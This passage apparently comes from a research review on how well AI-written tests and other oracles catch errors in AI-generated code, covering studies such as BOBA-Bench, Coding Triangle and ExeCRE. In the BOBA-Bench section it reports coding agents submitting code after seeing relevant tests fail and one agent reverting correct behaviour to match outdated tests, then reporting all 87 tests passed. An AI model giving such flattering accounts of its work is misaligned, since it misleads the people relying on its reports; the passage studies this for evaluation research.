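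A test that the generator writes after seeing its own code is the least independent source of the expected answer. A test that it writes from the requirement alone is more independent. Other programs written for the same task are usually more independent still, especially if they come from other models. The most independent source is a person who knows what the software should do, or tests that such a person wrote.

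### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests become after it has seen the faulty program. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model wrote ten solutions to every problem in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which are sets of Python tasks.

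The researchers kept only solutions that ran but gave a wrong output. This excluded programs that crashed, which running the code exposes most easily. They also discarded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task they kept the solution that failed the fewest. The remaining errors were therefore fairly subtle.

The same model then wrote tests, either in a new conversation that contained only the task description or in one where the faulty program was its own previous reply. An error counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. The tests detected about 25% of the errors when the model wrote them in a new conversation and 14% when it wrote them after the faulty program.

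Konstantinou and colleagues also showed the model the description and the faulty code together in a new conversation, with and without extra instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement lost compared with generating tests from the description alone.

| Model | Code in the same conversation | Code in a new conversation | With step-by-step reasoning | With a self-check of the tests |
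|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

Telling the model to reason step by step about the expected behaviour before writing its tests did not help. The loss was about the same as without the instruction, and considerably larger for GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the model to check its tests afterwards made little difference. Having it summarise the code first was slightly worse than showing the code alone, with an average loss of 15.5 points.

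The first two columns are similar, so the harm seems to come from seeing the code, whether or not the conversation presents it as the model's own work. Starting a new session will therefore do little to improve the tests if the developer pastes the program into it. Unlike a reviewer, someone writing tests from a requirement doesn't need to see the code.

The models seemed to make little use of the description when they were also given the code. Tests based on both detected only 1.9 points more errors than tests based on the code alone. On MBPP, tests based only on deliberately weakened descriptions still detected, on average, 11 to 14 points more errors than tests based on the original descriptions and the code.

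Even the better arrangement missed three-quarters of the errors. Many were probably hard for anyone to find, since the researchers had selected subtle ones. The model may also have misread the description in the same way when writing the program and the tests. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't also have each model write tests for the other models' faulty programs.

### Wrong inputs or wrong expected answers

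Tests written from the description alone detected the most errors, even though they often triggered the fewest. The tests written after the code must therefore have reached the faulty behaviour but expected the wrong result. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected answers directly, but they tentatively reach the same conclusion after ruling out two other explanations.

Claude Haiku 4.5 detected fewer errors when it had to check its own work, even though it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone. Writing fewer tests after seeing the code is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop in detection. Lower coverage is also unlikely to explain it. Average line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, was above 95% for every model both from the description alone and in the continued conversation, so a developer would not have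 noticed the difference from a coverage report.

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separated inputs from expected answers more directly. Models wrote solutions to 200 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder, then tested them in two ways. In one, the model chose the inputs and stated the expected answers. In the other, it generated random inputs, and a correct official solution supplied the answers.

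The models' solutions passed up to 5% more often than on AtCoder's own tests when the expected outputs were the official ones, and up to 40% more often when the models supplied them. These are the largest gaps observed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that wrong expected answers matter much more than poorly chosen inputs. Some models passed their own tests on a group of hard problems that they never solved.

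The self-written tests were still somewhat useful, because the solutions did not pass all of them. But models often cannot tell which tests are wrong. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to judge individual test cases. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, accepted up to 90% of the official ones, which were all correct. When the models judged cases they had written themselves, most of their mistakes were accepting a wrong expected output.

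This doesn't establish that the models favoured their own tests, because they did not judge wrong tests written by other models. The evidence on programs comes a little closer to that kind of comparison. DeepSeek-V3 was more inclined to call its own solutions correct than it was to call QwQ-32B's correct, but the study reports no significance test for the difference.

### Why agents' own tests catch so little

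In BOBA-Bench, passing an agent's own tests hardly lowered the chance of a hidden failure. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 failed and 300 successful submissions from an earlier set of runs by five models. Agents had run the project's existing tests before 85% of the failed submissions and 80% of the successful ones, so running those tests was no sign that the work was correct.

Sometimes the agent submitted code after seeing it fail a relevant test. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions (14%), the agent's output mentioned a test that the code later failed in the hidden check, and the last mention of that test showed a failure. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary of the results.

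In other cases the agent trusted an outdated test. Claude Fable 5 had to add one function to lkml, an open-source Python library. When it ran the project's tests, two failed because they required a colon after a name. An earlier request had specified a format without the colon, but nobody had updated the visible tests, so their expected answers were wrong. The agent read the results accurately but put the colon back, which broke behaviour that two earlier requests had established. It then reported that all 87 tests passed.

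Tests that models write from the requirement alone have a different problem. They often reject correct programs, as test suites written by four models did in BOBA-Bench. Those suites rejected between 13% and 84% of wrong programs for the same requests, depending on the model, but these estimates are very uncertain because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

This helps explain why the BOBA-Bench reviewers, who could run the code but supplied the expected answers themselves, did so poorly. Cuadron and Gupta checked whether each reviewer's tests failed the wrong program and passed its correct twin. Claude Opus 5.5's tests did so in 13% of cases, the highest share of the ten models, and GLM-5.3-Flash's did so in 2%.

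### Using other programs as the oracle

A developer without a trusted test can have a model write several programs for the same task and compare their outputs. This resembles voting in N-version programming, except that the majority output becomes the expected answer for testing another program. As in N-version programming, if most of the programs make the same mistake, the wrong output will count as correct.

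In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to improve on a simple vote by estimating how reliable each program is. For each problem, a model writes ten reference programs using slow, straightforward methods, which models are more likely to implement correctly. A model also describes the permitted inputs in a structured format, and ordinary software uses this description to generate hundreds of small random inputs. The system runs every reference program on every input and records whether each output matches the most common one.

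It then applies the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining labels from several people who each make mistakes. Here the programs take the place of the people. Each input has a hidden state, which is whether the programs that match the most common output are the reliable ones or the programs that differ from it are. Let p(q) be the share of inputs in state q, and let πⱼ(a | q) be the chance that program j shows pattern a (matching or differing) in that state. The probability of the patterns on one input is

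P(a₁, …, a₁₀) = Σ p(q) × π₁(a₁ | q) × π₂(a₂ | q) × … × π₁₀(a₁₀ | q),

where the sum is over the two states. Nobody knows the states or the error rates at the start, so the method estimates them in turn. It uses the current error rates to guess the state of each input, then uses those guesses to recalculate the error rates, and repeats until the numbers settle.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which a coupon is valid if an order comes to at least $25 and has at least three items. Three programs implement the rule correctly. Two wrongly require more than $25, and two wrongly require more than three items. On an order of exactly $25 with five items, only the first faulty pair gives the wrong answer, and on a $40 order with three items, only the second pair does. But on an order of exactly $25 with three items, all four faulty programs reject the coupon and outvote the three correct ones.

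A simple agreement score hardly separates the correct programs (13/21) from the faulty ones (11/21). The Dawid–Skene model also uses the other inputs, on which each faulty pair disagrees with all the other programs, and rates the correct programs much higher.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

The multiplication in the formula assumes that, once the state of an input is known, the programs' errors are independent. Four programs that each fail on 10% of inputs will all fail together on one input in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if the errors all come from the same misreading. In the second case, a method that assumes independence will treat the programs' agreement as much stronger evidence than it is.

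The coupon example works because the faulty programs contain two different bugs. If all four had the same bug, every input that exposed it would split the programs into the same two groups, four against three, and the outputs alone could not show which group was right. If all ten programs had the same bug, they would agree on every input and score near 1.

Dong and colleagues tested how much shared errors matter on 233 cases in which at least one reference program was right and at least one was wrong. When all the wrong programs gave identical outputs, the method chose a wrong program as its reference in 10.2% of cases. When the wrong programs fell into five or more groups with different outputs, it did so in 10.0%. The researchers conclude that the method is robust to shared errors.

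That conclusion is too strong. The cases with identical wrong outputs averaged only 1.9 wrong programs out of ten, so the programs sharing a mistake were usually a small minority. The cases with five or more groups averaged 7.8. A fair comparison would keep the number of wrong programs the same and vary only how similar they were. The test also leaves out every case where all ten programs were wrong, which is where a shared misreading would do the most harm.

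Within these limits, ExeCRE worked fairly well. Dong and colleagues used it to help models correct their own solutions to 182 recent LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5.2 solved 62.7% of the problems in one attempt, 69.9% with TextGrad, an existing method in which the model criticises its own work, and 72.8% with ExeCRE. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the gain over TextGrad was only one percentage point, from 31.5% to 32.5%.

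The bigger difference was in false alarms. With GPT-5.2, TextGrad criticised code that was already correct on an average of 113 of the 182 problems, compared with 14 for ExeCRE. This is partly because ExeCRE uses a reference program only if the program's estimated reliability is at least 0.95. Otherwise it relies on the public tests that come with the problem. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it relied on the public tests for about half the problems.

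A high score was also less reliable when the model was weak, since a weak model's programs can evidently agree with one another and still be wrong. About 88% of the reference programs that ExeCRE accepted from GPT-5.2 were correct, compared with only 50% of those from Llama-3.1-8B.

All ten reference programs came from the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing families would help. Zhang and colleagues found that faulty programs by language models had very similar test results, with most pairs scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Results were even more alike for programs by the same model, and more varied for programs by people. But the measure also counts tests that both programs pass. If two programs each fail a different one of 20 tests, they agree on 18 tests and disagree on two, so they score (18 − 2)/20, or 0.8. A high score is therefore weak evidence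 that two programs contain the same mistake.

### One message from outside

BOBA-Bench's hidden tests, written by the projects' human developers, are the most independent oracle that researchers have tested with coding agents. In the main experiment, agents never saw the results of these tests. Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the experiment with one change. If any of the chain's hidden tests failed after a request, the agent was told that verification had failed, but not what was wrong, and had one chance to repair the code before the next request. The final request in each chain had no repair round.

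Each request and each repair took place in a new conversation. Across the ten models, the average share of chains that ended with all tests passing rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically significant for seven models. The message helped even though it contained only one piece of information, which suggests that agents can often fix an error once they know it exists.

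The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that the agent has to work out its earlier change again, because the repair starts without the conversation in which the agent wrote the code.

In another version of the experiment, five models kept one conversation for the whole chain. These agents repaired 29% to 45% of their failed requests after one message. They failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after a failed repair. Some of this gap may arise because easily repaired errors tend to occur in easier projects.

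Starting a new conversation did not help when the models were told nothing about the failure. Cuadron and Gupta restarted three of the models this way on the same broken code. Two did about as well on the next request as they had in the original conversation, and Claude Fable 5 did slightly worse. This is consistent with the review results, where the evidence for fresh sessions is also weak.

### Saying which test failed

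Agents repaired more errors when the message also named the failing tests. The table shows the share of failures repaired under each protocol.

| Protocol and model | Message only, one round | Failing tests named, one round | Message only, up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation per chain, GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| One conversation per chain, Kimi K3 | 29.5% | 46.8% | 52.6% |
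| New conversation each time, Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% |
| New conversation each time, GPT-6.1 | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% |

The two protocols started from different sets of failures, so the upper and lower halves of the table are not directly comparable. Within each row, naming the tests once worked clearly better than sending a single message without names. Three rounds of the message without names worked about as well as naming the tests once when the rounds took place in one conversation, but even four rounds did much worse in new conversations.

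An agent that sees a test name such as "test_argument_decorator" knows which behaviour to examine. Without the name, an agent that misread the requirement has to find the mistake unaided, and a second or third rejection gives it no new information. But in new conversations, Opus 5.5 changed more code when it knew the test names, and so broke a passing test in 12.0% of repair rounds, compared with 7.2% when it didn't know them.

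### When the message is wrong

An outside check may also reject correct work. To measure the effect, Cuadron and Gupta used 100 chains and sent the failure message after every real failure and after a fixed share of correct submissions. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra each worked through every chain in a single conversation.

| False rejection rate | Chains completed by GPT-5.6 | Chains completed by GPT-6 Astra |
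|---|---|---|
| No outside check | 44% | 49% |
| 0% | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 58% | 64% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered results by at most two points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit. The agents disputed a false alarm by resubmitting unchanged code in only about 1% of cases. Their changes were usually harmless, and the work still passed about 98% of the time, but the damage built up because each chain contained so many false alarms.

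False alarms did more damage when each repair began in a new conversation. When the check rejected 10% of correct submissions, false alarms led agents to break a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases, depending on the model, compared with less than 2% on average in a continuing conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76% of the 100 chains with a perfect check, 71% when the check rejected 10% of correct submissions, 67% when it rejected half of them, and 69% with no check. With only 100 chains, the drop from 76% to 71% could be due to chance.

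These results suggest that a model reviewer would be a poor source for the message. As reviewers in BOBA-Bench, the three GPT models rejected about half of the correct programs. In this experiment, false alarms at roughly that rate cancelled most of the gain. The GPT models also missed many wrong programs, whereas the check in this experiment reported every real failure. The Claude reviewers would raise few false alarms but also report few failures.

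### How far execution breaks the correlation

According to the formula for surviving errors, review catches fewer errors when the reviewer tends to miss them in the same places where the generator makes them. Running the code reduces this covariance, but how much depends on the error and on where the expected answer comes from.

Running a program can reveal crashes and endless loops without the model having to judge whether the code is correct. If a model wrongly predicts that its program handles an empty list, running the program on one will still show the crash. The remaining risk is that the model omits the empty list from its tests as well as its code. Randomly generated inputs, as in ExeCRE, reduce this risk without requiring anyone to know the right output.

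Tests supplied by someone else also keep the generator's misreading out of the expected answer. They can still miss errors, because outside testers can overlook the same difficult inputs, as Knight and Leveson warned. Some of the hidden tests in BOBA-Bench were also stricter than the written request. But these are the testers' errors and don't result from the generator checking its own work.

Running the code helps least when the model has misread the requirement, as in the programs that calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle around them. Even if the same model tests such a program with an obtuse triangle, which could reveal the error, it may calculate the expected radius with the same wrong formula, and the program will pass. Detection was higher when the model wrote the test before the code, and one reason is probably that this gave it another chance to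 read the requirement correctly. That doesn't help when the model misreads the requirement the same way every time.

Comparing several programs helps if some of them interpret the requirement differently, but not if they all make the same mistake. If the description omits a requirement, every program will be written without it. Zietsman's medical coding rule was omitted in this way. Running the program would have produced a code that looked normal, and only someone who knew the rule could have said that it was wrong.
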